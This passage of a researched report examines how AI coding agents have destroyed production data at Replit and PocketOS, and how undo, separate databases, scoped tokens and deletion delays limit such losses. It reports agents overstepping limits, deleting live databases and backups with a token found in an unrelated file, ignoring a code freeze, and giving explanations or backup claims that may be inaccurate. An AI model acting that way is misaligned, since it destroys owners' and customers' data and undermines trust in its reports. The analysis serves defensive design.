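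Crane's demand for confirmation drew the most technical criticism. One Hacker News commenter asked where in an API anyone would type "DELETE". Others predicted that an agent would answer yes, and that if deletion took two requests, it would look up the second and send it too. One concluded that the fix "needs to be permissions rather than ergonomics". Another had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would destroy and a random code valid only for that change. The caller must send the code back to proceed. This helps prevent unexpected damage, but an agent that receives the code can return it, so meeting Crane's demand requires a confirmation that reaches a person separately.

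A commenter named jeremyccrane, presumably Crane himself, wrote in the same thread that all destructive actions should require human intervention. Another commenter replied that nobody could then automate a deletion, which is most of the point of having it in an API, and preferred cooling-off periods, finer permissions, and delete protection for volumes that matter. Amazon's cloud service already offers delete protection on some products, as a setting that must be turned off in a separate request before a deletion can go through. Finer permissions matter most, though, because an agent whose token can also turn off that setting can still delete the data.

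Abdelwahab agrees that tokens should have scopes that match the task, but he disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. According to his post, a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment, and outside apps can request specific permissions from a user. The token in this case covered the whole account, and he admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway therefore had more limits than Crane knew of, but account, workspace and project tokens restrict *where* a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict *what* it can do, so that a token made for managing domain names could never delete a database. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps.

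SaaStr asked Replit for much the same. It wanted agents to get production access only with explicit, temporary human authorization, and everything they did to be logged. It also said that agents should start with minimal permissions and earn more, and that companies should verify their recovery procedures independently rather than rely on an agent's output about backups. SaaStr credited Replit with fixing most of what had gone wrong in July, but it headed the last part of its assessment "A Great Start. But Is It Enough?" It advised using these platforms for prototypes and non-critical applications until the industry matured.

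The shared argument is roughly this:

1. Instructions change the odds of what an agent does, but they don't stop it.
2. An agent may use any permission its token carries, including permissions that the token's owner never knew about.
3. Those permissions may cover the copies as well as the live data.
4. Even a successful restore leaves some loss behind.
5. Therefore recovery limits the loss, and preventing it is a job for tokens and interfaces.

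The second premise is a problem for the separation view because a forgotten token can give access to live data. The third is a problem for the undo view. Crane is an interested party who had already contacted lawyers, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he was criticized too. On Hacker News, many blamed him for giving an agent so much access and for keeping no independent backup. But these critics mostly agree with Crane that the failure lay in what the agent was able to do. They disagree with him about whose job it was to restrict the agent.

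### Why vendors hold two views at once

Most vendors provide both undo and separation. Masad offered both in the same post, and Replit now has a recovery method for each of its two databases. Neon sells branches as a way to undo mistakes and as isolated environments where agents can test without touching production. Railway's post includes both, along with limited tokens.

The undo and separation views are compatible: the agent can experiment freely on a copy, without access to the live data, and a restore is available if that separation fails. They conflict only when an agent reaches the live data anyway. On the undo view, restoring the data solves the problem and work can continue, but on the separation view, a safeguard that should never fail has failed, even if every row is recovered.

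### What "tolerable" means

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to handle:

expected loss = number of destructive actions × loss per action

Separation lowers the first factor and recovery lowers the second. Restricting tokens also lowers the first factor, and it helps keep the second low if it stops agents from reaching the backups.

In an invented example, a company's agents run 2,000 sessions a month, and one session in 10,000 destroys live data at a cost of $50,000. The company should expect 0.2 destructive sessions a month, for a loss of $10,000. If restoring the data cuts the cost to $2,000 each time, the expected loss falls to $400 a month. If people then run ten times as many sessions because they feel safe knowing they can undo mistakes, it rises to $4,000.

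| Invented case | Sessions a month | Destructive actions a month | Loss per action | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restore | 2,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Working restore | 2,000 | 0.2 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Working restore, ten times the sessions | 20,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| The same, with each session ten times as risky | 20,000 | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| No restore, but separation stops nine in ten | 2,000 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
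| Working restore and the same separation | 2,000 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 |

The rise from $400 to $4,000 does not refute the undo view, because the expected loss per session is 20 cents in both cases, against $5 without a restore. If an extra session is worth more than 20 cents to the company, it gains by running more. The worse danger is that people are also less careful during each session. If that made a destructive action ten times as likely, the company would expect to lose $40,000 a month, four times what it lost before it had a restore.

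Restores also fail. If one in ten did, and the company bore the full $50,000 each time, the average loss per action would be 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $50,000, or $6,800. At the original 2,000 sessions, that comes to $1,360 a month, of which $1,000 is due to failed restores. A company in this position would gain more from making its restores reliable than from making them faster.

A company can also be ruined by a single loss even when its average monthly loss is affordable. At 0.2 destructive actions a month, the chance of at least one within a year is about 91%, if sessions are independent. A small firm with $30,000 in the bank can't survive a $50,000 loss. So "tolerable" should mean that the expected loss is well below what the agents are worth and that no single loss is ruinous. Separation that stops nine in ten destructive actions cuts the yearly chance of the $50,000 loss to about 21%, but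 doesn't make the loss smaller. A restore does, which is the best reason for a company to want one even if it believes that its separation is nearly perfect.

The model includes losses but not who bears them. Crane's customers were rental firms, and people arrived to collect cars when the firms had no record of their reservations. Neither the firms nor the drivers had agreed to take that risk.

### Whether undo makes people careless

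The fourth row of the table depends on a guess that people watch an agent less closely when they can easily undo its work. Neither Neon's pages nor Railway's post gives figures on this. Lemkin's posts are an unusually long anecdote, and the evidence in them is mixed.

Easy undo can't explain his carelessness before the deletion, because he didn't yet know that the rollback covered his database. He later admitted that he had "no fallback plan", no manual backups and no proper oversight of the agent. After learning what the rollback covered, he rolled back constantly and supervised more. He came to estimate that checking and testing make up 60% of the work on a real application, and he told readers never to trust an agent's claim that something works. SaaStr's *We've Built 12 Vibe Coded Apps Used 800,000 Times* puts daily maintenance at 30 to 60 minutes. He found that every session took "full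 cognitive presence", and he eventually stopped for about 90 days because it had worn him out.

Over the same period he gave agents far more to do. In 2025 he wrote that he wouldn't trust any vibe coding platform with SaaStr's ten years of articles, and kept them on WordPress, an older and more predictable system. He later reported rebuilding the SaaStr site with vibe coding. By SaaStr's 2026 conference, the company had three people and more than 21 agents. By then he advised reviewing every output of a new agent for 30 days, after which he expects it to be reliable.

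This resembles the third row of the table, with many more sessions and a fairly watchful user. But Lemkin credits his growing trust to better models and months of feedback, and says little about undo as a reason. He had also suffered a public loss that most users haven't, and he runs events at which Replit's executives appear. His case shows that easy undo and close supervision can go together, but it isn't evidence of how a platform's average customer behaves. A platform could find that out from its own logs, for instance by comparing how often users read proposed changes before one-click restore became available and after.

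### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, each of which changes a number in the model.

- **Does separation hold?** If an agent has no route to live data, the number of destructive actions is zero and the rest hardly matters. If it has even one, through a published migration or a stray token, Masad's "categorically" is too strong.
- **Do the copies survive the agent?** The undo view assumes that they do. If one command can remove the database along with its backups, the loss per action returns to the full amount in exactly the cases where the restore was needed.
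- **What does a restore leave lost?** The $2,000 in the example stands for orders placed after the recovery point, hours of closure and the work of piecing records together. Were the true figure $20,000, the restore would still help, but few owners would call the mistake tolerable.
- **Do branches work for many agents at once?** The undo view invites people to run more agents, and its safest version gives each one a disposable copy. That requires copies that stay cheap in large numbers, and a way to bring the useful changes back together when several agents have altered the same tables.

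## Whether separate development data keeps agents away from live data

Replit has spent more than a year closing routes from development to live data that an agent could use. Some remain, and Replit's documentation is detailed enough to trace how a change moves through them.

### From one database to two

Replit's customers had seen the problem with a single shared database before July 2025. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer with a live application asked how to keep improving it without overwriting users' data. A reply called this "a deep-rooted challenge" and explained that Replit didn't directly allow separate databases. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit blog post by Joe Thom, notes that sharing one database did make changes simple, because a column added during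 development was already in the live application.

Replit released separate databases in beta that July, at first only for new applications, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. Digital Watch reported that the split required developers to move their changes into production by hand, and that many of Replit's customers had never heard of a migration.

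On 4 December 2025, Replit began hosting new development databases on its own infrastructure, Helium, instead of Neon. The next day, Replit (2025) announced that the new database was generally available and the default for all new applications. Production databases stayed on Neon (Replit, *Production Databases*), so an application's test data and live data now sit on different systems. Replit doesn't charge extra for the development database but bills for the production database's computing and storage. An automated tool also replaced manual migration, and Plushcap (2025) dates Replit's post about it to December 2025.

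### Why the agent can't write to production

An application on Replit finds its database through the connection string in a variable called DATABASE_URL. According to Replit, the variable has one value in the workspace, where the agent works, and another in the published application. Normally, a script that the agent runs uses the workspace's value.

Separate databases protect live data even if the agent forgets that they are separate. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a forum user describes months of explaining to the agent that development runs on Helium and production on Neon. The agent kept concluding that the two shared a database. Under the old design, an agent confused about which data was real could destroy it. Here the confusion wasted the user's time, because the agent had been writing to the development database all along and none of that data would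 reach production.

According to Replit, the agent has also been able to query the production database in read-only mode since 13 February 2026. The mug shop's agent can therefore look up why a particular customer's order failed, so the owner has one less reason to give it the password to the live database.

### A dropped column, from edit to live table

The agent's changes to the database structure can still reach production when the owner publishes the app. Suppose the mug shop's orders table has a column for gift notes. The live table holds 9,000 orders, 3,100 of them with a note, and the development table holds twelve invented orders. The owner asks the agent to simplify the order form, and the agent removes the gift-note field from the code and drops the column from the development database.

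The shop keeps working as before because the published application still runs the old code on the live table. The owner can restore the development column by returning to a checkpoint. The shop may run this way for weeks while the agent makes dozens of other changes.

When the owner selects Publish, Replit runs drizzle-kit, a command-line program from the open-source database toolkit Drizzle. The program compares the two schemas and generates the SQL commands that would make the production schema match the development one. It doesn't need a record of the agent's individual edits. In this case it finds one difference and produces a command like this:

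`ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN gift_note;`

Plushcap's summary calls the approach deterministic, meaning the same two schemas always produce the same commands. No language model decides what to run on the live database. But the commands are meant to make the live schema match the development schema, which the agent designed.

Many projects that use Drizzle define "db:push" as a script that runs drizzle-kit directly against a database. If Lemkin's project did so, then drizzle-kit emptied his database, and Replit now uses a version of the same program to update live databases. The difference is that Replit now runs other steps first.

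Replit first tries the commands on a Neon branch of the production database, so if a command fails there, the live table is untouched. Dropping the gift notes succeeds, and the Publish pane flags it as a change that could remove data. The owner can then select "Create preview deploy", an optional step that starts a temporary copy of the application on the migrated branch.

The owner opens the preview, places a test order and looks through some old ones. Everything works, because the new code never uses gift notes. A preview is good for catching an application that breaks on the new structure, but the owner has to look for data that the new application no longer displays.

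Then the owner approves the change. Replit publishes in five stages: provision, security scan, build, bundle and promote. The migration runs during the build, but the new version goes live only in the last stage. Until then, the old code could look for a column that no longer exists, which is presumably one reason Replit sometimes stops the application briefly. When publishing finishes, the 3,100 notes are gone from the live table, even though the agent never connected to it.

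The owner can still use a point-in-time restore, but restoring just the data would fix the shop only until the next publication, because the development schema would still lack the column and drizzle-kit would generate the same command again. Replit therefore advises restoring the database, rolling the code back to the matching checkpoint and publishing again.

Publishing doesn't copy row deletions to the live database. If an agent empties the development orders table but leaves its columns in place, the development and live schemas still match, so publishing has no changes to apply and the owner loses only the twelve test orders.

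### Changes that a comparison of schemas can't interpret

Comparing two schemas shows where they differ but not why. If the agent renames "price" to "unit_price" in development, the schemas differ in the same way as if it had deleted "price" and added an unrelated column. The Publish pane therefore asks the user to confirm a rename. According to Replit, if the user doesn't confirm it, "the data is dropped."

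A user who has never thought about columns can easily answer this question wrong, and the wrong answer still produces a valid command. Several other risky changes are more likely to fail visibly. A required field without a default value can't be added to a table that already has rows. A rule that every email address must be unique fails if two customers share one, and a text column can't become a number column if someone has typed "about ten" in it. Twelve clean test orders may reveal none of these problems, but the trial on a branch of production should.

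Some changes to a database's structure also require rewriting its data. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a Replit user who says he first worked with databases in 1989 wanted to turn a plain text column into one that accepts only a fixed list of values. He would normally write a script that changes the column and converts the existing entries in one operation, timed to match the new code. He found no way to do this on Replit, whose production databases were still in beta, and was "pretty sure this WILL break my data", though he didn't report any loss. The trial on a branch may well have stopped the change, but he would still have needed a script to convert the data.

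The tool applies changes to tables, columns, indexes, constraints, views and row-level security policies, which are the rules about which users may see which rows. It doesn't copy functions, grants (permissions) or triggers (code that the database runs whenever a certain kind of change occurs). If an agent adds a trigger that blocks the deletion of paid orders, the owner can test it successfully in development and publish, but the live orders won't have that protection.

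### Warnings that someone has to understand

Two users' reports on Replit's forum describe problems with the approval step. The first, *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, concerns an application whose next publication would have dropped a column called "idempotency_key" from three tables. An idempotency key is an identifier that stops a program from processing the same request twice, such as charging a customer again after a double click. The user said the columns existed and worked in development, and suspected that the publishing system was comparing production with an outdated record of the development schema. The user had been waiting nine days for an answer from support.

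No one in the post confirms that diagnosis, and the agent or the user may have caused the mismatch in some other way. The warning worked because the user read it, knew what the columns were for, and didn't approve. Someone who had only asked the agent for "a sign-up page that works" would see three unfamiliar names and a button that publishes the application. Refusing also meant the user couldn't release anything else while the dispute lasted.

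In the other case, from the same thread as the 1989 veteran's complaint, a user intentionally had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. The project had its own migration scripts, and the user had turned on the "ignoreDatabaseMigrations" setting to keep Replit's tool from interfering, but a dialog about conflicts still appeared. The user asked Replit whether pressing Submit would change the live database or only close the dialog, and hadn't heard back.

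Both users knew far more about databases than Replit's typical customer. If they couldn't tell what approval would do, approval from an operations manager with no coding skills is a weak check. It is still much better than the July arrangement, in which nobody was asked. But an owner who can't understand the warning is likely to ask the agent that made the change whether it is safe to continue.

### Routes that skip the migration check

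Besides editing live records by hand, an owner can run SQL commands on the production database from a console, although Replit describes manual SQL as an unsupported method with limited help available. The agent can reach the live data through this console with the owner's help. Suppose the owner asks for a command that marks order 512 as shipped, and the agent's answer omits the condition that limits it to that order:

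`UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped';`

Pasted into the production console, this marks every order as shipped. The agent has no permission to do that, but the owner does.

Published code is a wider route to live data, because every useful application writes to its own live database. An agent might add a nightly job that deletes abandoned shopping baskets after 30 days and get the condition wrong, so that it also deletes paid orders of the same age. All twelve orders in the development database are recent, so the test deletes nothing. The schema doesn't change, so drizzle-kit finds no difference and the Publish pane shows no data-loss warning. The published job then deletes the first real order on the night it turns 30 days old, even though the separation of the databases has worked as designed.

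A published application can also change its own schema. The application belonging to the user with 84 tables ran a script called "start-prod.sh" whenever it started, which applied the project's migrations to production. Professional developers often do the same. An agent could therefore put a database command into the startup script, where it would run with the production connection string and without the Publish pane's comparison. Even "db:push" could reach production again this way if the owner publishes a startup script without reading it.

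Until recently, at least, a person had to publish the agent's code. According to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Replit introduced a Monitoring Agent on 23 October 2026 that investigates problems in live applications and tests its own fixes. An experimental setting called Auto-republish lets it publish those fixes too. Once the user turns on this setting, alerts and automatic fixing, the agent's code can reach live data without human review. A fix that changes the schema may still have to wait for approval, but the basket job wouldn't need a schema change.

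The remaining route to live data is the production connection string, which works from anywhere. An agent that obtains it can connect directly as the user who owns the data. The string appears in the production database's settings and among the published application's secrets. Replit warns users not to paste it into a chat because it contains the password, but a user who wants help with a connection error might do so anyway. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, when an agent working in a staging environment used a token that also worked outside it.

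Replit's development databases on Helium accept connections only from within the application, whereas anyone with the connection string could open and change the old ones on Neon. Outside tools can still connect to the production database with its connection string. In August 2026, Replit added a way to replace the production credentials and an automatic scan of the agent's changes for passwords written into the code (Replit, 2026). Replacing the credentials makes a leaked string useless, but someone must first realize that it has leaked.

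### Applications outside the split

Replit's present rules apply to applications on its current infrastructure. Older applications and those with an external database can have weaker separation between development and live data, or none, and their owners may not know it.

| Setup | Are test and live data separate? | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replit before July 2025 | No | Build a workaround |
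| Replit, with an older development database at Neon | If the owner has created a production database | Turn on "Create production database" when publishing |
| Replit, with a development database on Helium | Yes, by default | Publish the application |
| Replit, with an outside database | Only if the owner sets up two | Create and connect both databases |
| Base44, as a user described it before a requested change | No | Ask Base44 for a separate database |

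The automatic move described in the second row may not reach every older application. Replit's *Create production database when publishing* tells owners of these applications to open the publishing settings and turn on the production database themselves. Replit's upgrade to Helium is automatic, but it starts only when someone opens the project in the editor, and in most cases it moves only the development database. An application published in early 2025 and never reopened could therefore have missed both steps. Replit's documentation still explains how to check whether the two connection strings lead to the same database.

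Under Replit's old system, a copied project kept the original's connection string, so both projects and their published versions used one database. An agent experimenting in the copy could therefore damage the original's live data. Replit now gives each copy its own development database, and it shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026.

The forum thread *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!* shows how hard it can be for users to know which database setup they have. A user wrote that the agent had deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. One reply said the agent should no longer be able to touch a production database, and asked whether the live application was running on the development database by accident. The user's replies don't settle the question, and the account of the deletions is unconfirmed. The suggested explanation is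 plausible because the application would look the same to customers on either database.

Some Replit users keep their data outside Replit at Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases, and store the connection string among the project's secrets. Replit's database tool shows only the databases that Replit manages, and the agent's read-only rule applies to Replit's production database. If the workspace and the published application use the same outside connection, the project again has one database for development and live data. An owner can avoid this by using two outside databases with separate connection strings, but has to know that the problem exists.

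An outside database can also keep the agent further from the data. The veteran from the forum had used Supabase before moving to Replit's own database. With Supabase, the agent could only write instructions, which he applied to the database himself. He was "loving" the new arrangement, in which the agent changes the development tables directly. The old method let someone who understood databases check every change, but most of Replit's customers would have copied the instructions across without being able to judge them.

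Base44, another AI app builder, had a similar problem to Replit's. A customer posting as Seisoku Support reported in *Non prod prod database* that any change to the database directly affected the live website. The customer asked for a completely separate preview database and for publishing to apply its migrations to the live database, which is essentially Replit's design. The request is now marked as completed, but that status doesn't tell us whether separation is the default or covers existing applications. Replit's history suggests that owners should check both.

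### Stopped or delayed

On a Replit application with separate development and live databases, an agent can't damage live rows while it builds. If it runs a careless command, misreads an empty query or ignores a code freeze, customers' orders are unaffected. The separation protects against accidents like the one in July, and probably against most mistakes an agent can make in the middle of a task.

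Separate development data only delays harmful schema changes and faulty code. The schema changes reach the live tables when the owner approves them, and the code goes live at publication. The delay is useful because the owner can reverse a dropped column in development before it does any harm. How much it helps depends on the owner. One who publishes once a week and tries out the application in between has days to notice that the gift notes are missing, while one who publishes ten times a day has perhaps an hour and will have seen the warning dialog often enough to stop reading it.

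Separation doesn't reduce the damage from a leaked production password or from a command that the owner pastes into the live console. It makes destructive actions much rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so Masad's "categorically" was too strong. The accidents that still happen look like ordinary changes, approved by the owner or carried out by the application itself, so they are likely to take longer to notice than an empty database.

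## Whether the backups survive the agent

When an agent finds a token that works on live systems, separate development data no longer protects the owner, who then needs a copy of the data that the token can't destroy. PocketOS, Jer Crane's car rental software company, had no recent copy of that kind of its own when an agent deleted its production database in April 2026. It recovered because its database host, Railway, had kept one.

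### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment. To keep people from blaming a cheap setup, Crane stressed that he had paid for the most expensive kind of model and written explicit safety rules for the project.

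According to Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. He later opened the file on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which confirms that the token was stored there unprotected, outside any secrets manager (a program that stores passwords and releases them only to authorized software). ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and advertises it at the end of the article, but the writer did go through the files with Crane.

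The agent then sent one request to Railway's API to delete a volume. The request included the volume's identifier but did not mention staging or production. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared too. Crane concluded from a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says a *cascading delete*, in which deleting one record automatically deletes the records that depend on it, made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. This suggests that some of the backup data still existed after it stopped appearing there. PocketOS couldn't have known that weekend which explanation was right. The newest backup it could restore was three months old,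 so it went back to work with three months of records missing.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation Lemkin got from Replit's agent, this may not describe what led to the deletion. ServiceNow's author asked Crane whether the text came from the original session or a later one, but the article doesn't include his answer. Whatever the agent's reasoning, the token worked across Crane's whole Railway account, so nothing confined the request to staging.

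### Thirty minutes or two days

Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote his post on Saturday 25 April. In a follow-up on Sunday, he credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with getting the data restored "within 30 minutes" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). Cooper gave ABC the same figure on Wednesday 29 April, counted from when his team connected with Crane.

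Other accounts differ on how long recovery took. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports two days, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (23 June 2026) reports about an hour. The OECD's incident monitor records a 30-hour outage.

Most of these figures measure different things. Two days is roughly the time from Friday afternoon to the restore, and 30 minutes covers only the last part of it. Crane counted 30 hours when he wrote his post, before the outage ended. SecureWorld's figure of an hour fits neither measure and appeared two months later without a source, so the figure Crane and Cooper agree on is more reliable.

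Crane's post leaves it unclear when the 30 minutes began. He wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quoted Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the post, he complained that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. Either way, the technical work took half an hour, and PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for someone at Railway who could do it.

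Railway says all the data came back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) qualifies this slightly, with "apparently in full". The OECD entry still lists "significant data loss", but its text is AI-generated and fits the situation on Saturday better than the outcome. Nobody has published a count of records before and after. PocketOS also had to sort out mismatched payment records from its time on the old backup.

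Which copy Railway used to recover the database is also less clear than most reports suggest. SecureWorld says it was the disaster backups, which Railway keeps off-site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center. Abdelwahab describes these backups and says that Railway recovered the database, but does not explicitly say that it used them to do so. The disaster backups are the most likely source, since PocketOS's own backups had vanished from its dashboard.

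### The safeguard that the API skipped

Railway had been adding delays to deletion for a year. In March 2025, it introduced a hold on deleted projects (Railway, *Changelog #0230*, 2025). In August, it did the same for volumes, which until then had been deleted permanently right away (Railway, 2025).

The volume delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. For eight more months, the API deleted volumes at once. Abdelwahab explains that scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. This makes some sense, because with a two-day delay, a script that creates and deletes a test volume every hour would leave 48 old ones awaiting deletion. But it meant that people had two days to reconsider a deletion they had confirmed on screen, and no time to reconsider one that a program had made in seconds.

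This kind of loss can happen without an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one through the API, but chose the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.

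The customer asked whether Railway had any copy, "even a block-level snapshot", from before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply didn't mention disaster backups. Railway's support system closed the thread as solved after nobody had posted in it for a while.

### Who could ask for the disaster backups

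Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up backups. If so, Railway should have had one of the volume deleted on 13 April. Railway's support answers from that spring suggest otherwise. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, from about March, an employee wrote that Railway didn't "maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". In *Volume accidentally overwritten*, from about April, Railway's support bot told a customer who had lost three months of data that no snapshots existed beyond those the customer had set up.

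After a major Railway outage on 19 and 20 May, a customer reported in *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart* that recent data was missing once the database came back. The bot gave a similar answer, that Railway had no internal snapshots unless the customer had enabled backups. Abdelwahab says the disaster backups exist for an emergency much like a platform outage.

The answers may reflect what customers are entitled to rather than what Railway stores. In early May, another customer cited Railway's post about PocketOS and asked the company to check its disaster copies for them also, because the dashboard showed no backups. According to docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a SQL command had removed every table from a business's production database, including its bookings and financial records.

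According to the answer pinned as the solution on Railway's forum, Railway couldn't roll back individual SQL queries. It had safeguards for deleting a volume through the API, which it considered an "infrastructure level event", but it treated running a SQL command inside a healthy database as an ordinary user action.

That didn't quite answer the question, because the customer wanted an older copy of the disk. A copy from the night before would have included the tables, whichever command removed them. The distinction also doesn't explain the 13 April case. That customer had deleted a volume through the same API, an infrastructure-level event by the same definition, and was still told the loss was permanent.

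Docrocket-mad accepted the explanation, but added that the PocketOS post "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". That seems fair, because although PocketOS benefited from a copy that no customer's token could delete, customers couldn't restore it themselves, and Railway decided case by case who got it. Crane's post had millions of views by then. It is hard to know how much that helped, but other customers can't count on the same attention.

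### What Railway changed

Railway closed the gap in its API within days. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deleting a volume through the API now takes effect after 48 hours, as it does in the dashboard. Railway attributed the change to the PocketOS incident and argued that an agent calls the next tool without the hesitation a person would feel before a bad command. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

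Under these rules, the PocketOS deletion would probably have been a brief outage. Crane noticed within minutes, and the volume would still have existed.

Progress on tokens is less clear. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers create them. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, customers welcomed the new delay but still asked for keys with narrower permissions. Railway's *Public API* groups the tokens customers create in the dashboard by where they can be used. If Crane's token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused the agent's request.

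But if the domain names the token was made to manage belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production, where it would presumably have allowed the deletion too. Railway has since offered access groups, which control the projects each team member can see, but it warns that turning them on doesn't change what a workspace token can reach.

Railway also wants agents to stop using raw tokens. Its remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, gives them short-lived credentials, access only to the projects the user selects, and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools can still include a harmful one, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there is too strong. The server also limits only what agents do through it. The PocketOS agent searched the disk and used the token it found, and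 an agent connected to the server could do the same if an old token were still in a file.

### How the 48-hour delay has worked

Later support threads show that the delay works but that customers easily misunderstand it. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that a volume stayed in the list after five attempts to delete it in different ways, even though Railway's command-line program and its API both reported success. The volume was in its 48-hour hold the whole time, which the success message hadn't mentioned.

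An agent could easily make the same mistake. It would get a message that the volume was gone, find it still listed, and might look for another way to remove it.

To cancel a deletion, the customer has to use a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. In July, a team that didn't know this deleted the wrong development volume. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the team tried to attach the volume to another service and browse its files, but Railway freezes a volume while its deletion is pending. The team lost about 1.7 GB of data that had been recoverable the whole time. Meirelon pointed out that the dashboard doesn't show volumes without a service, so someone who misses the email may see no sign that a deletion is pending.

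The length of the hold also matters. Suppose an agent deletes the mug shop's volume at 15:00 on a Friday, about when PocketOS lost its own. The hold ends at 15:00 on Sunday. An owner who doesn't read business email at weekends and returns to it at 9:00 on Monday is 18 hours too late.

A longer window would inconvenience customers. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, from May, a customer on the free plan couldn't set up a service again because the deleted volume still counted toward the plan's limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. If the API offered one, an agent trying to free up space could use it too.

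The delay also doesn't cover *wiping* a volume, which empties it without removing it, so wiping is now more dangerous than deleting. In *Production Data Loss*, a Railway forum thread also from May, a reply explained that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning that alarmed Crane, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

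In an unconfirmed report, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, the Railway customer siriuswitje (2026) claimed that during recovery from the May outage, Railway's own AI agent attached an empty volume to a database in place of one holding 433 MiB. If the agent only swapped the volumes, the old one may still have existed, unattached to any service, like the one meirelon couldn't find in the dashboard.

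### Which credential can delete the copy

The PocketOS case suggests checking, for any backup, whether the credential that can destroy the data can also destroy the copy. That depends on which credential the agent holds. With a database password, the agent can run SQL and empty every table, but SQL commands don't normally reach volume backups and snapshots because they are stored outside the database. With a token for the hosting account, the agent can delete the whole database and often its backups too.

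Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three kinds of protection, which survive different kinds of damage. Volume backups survive a bad SQL command, but they last only 48 hours after someone deletes the volume and don't survive a wipe. Point-in-time recovery, which Railway now offers for Postgres, copies the write-ahead log to a separate storage bucket and can restore the database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. The bucket is outside the volume but inside the customer's project. According to the guide, only dumps made with pg_dump survive if someone deletes the project.

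The guide's method for making these dumps doesn't quite achieve that. A small service runs pg_dump every night and uploads the file to a bucket that the customer creates "in your project", so a token that can delete the project could presumably delete the bucket too. The guide also suggests having the script remove old dumps, which means the script's keys must allow deletion. An agent that could read the service's settings would have both the database's connection string and the keys to its backups.

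The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is the better choice. The backup script's keys could let it add files but not delete them, and the storage company could remove old files on a schedule. At Railway's bucket price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, keeping 30 nightly dumps of 1 GB each would cost 45 cents a month. The password for the outside account needs to stay off the computer where the agent works, or the agent may find it, as it found Crane's token.

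Neon's snapshots also survive an agent that has only the database's connection string. But they belong to the same project as the database, and Neon's API has a command for deleting them, so an agent whose key can manage snapshots could remove every one. An agent that takes a snapshot before each risky change, as Neon recommends, poses the same risk if its key can also delete snapshots. A platform can avoid this by keeping the key on its own servers, where the agent can't access it, and taking snapshots at the agent's request.

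Replit's arrangement is closer to that. Its agent can't modify the production database, and Replit runs the Neon databases behind its applications. If the agent obtained the production connection string, it could empty the tables, but the point-in-time restore history would remain. Replit also keeps a removed database for seven days, which would cover the mug shop's weekend. The owner's Replit login is still a risk, because an agent working in the owner's browser could do whatever the owner can.

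A stricter solution is a backup that nobody can delete. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data for large businesses, offers "write once, read many" backups. According to Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), no user, role or agent can change or delete one, not even the account's administrator. This is the vendor's own claim, but the design fits the problem. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and the customer doesn't have to guess which of them could endanger the backup.

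A customer who makes such a backup by mistake has to keep paying for it, and a business that must erase someone's personal data on request can't erase it from the backup. A fixed expiry date limits both problems.

| Copy | If the agent has the database password | If the agent has a token or key for the hosting account |
|---|---|---|
| Railway volume backup | Survives | Lasts 48 hours after a deletion, lost at once after a wipe |
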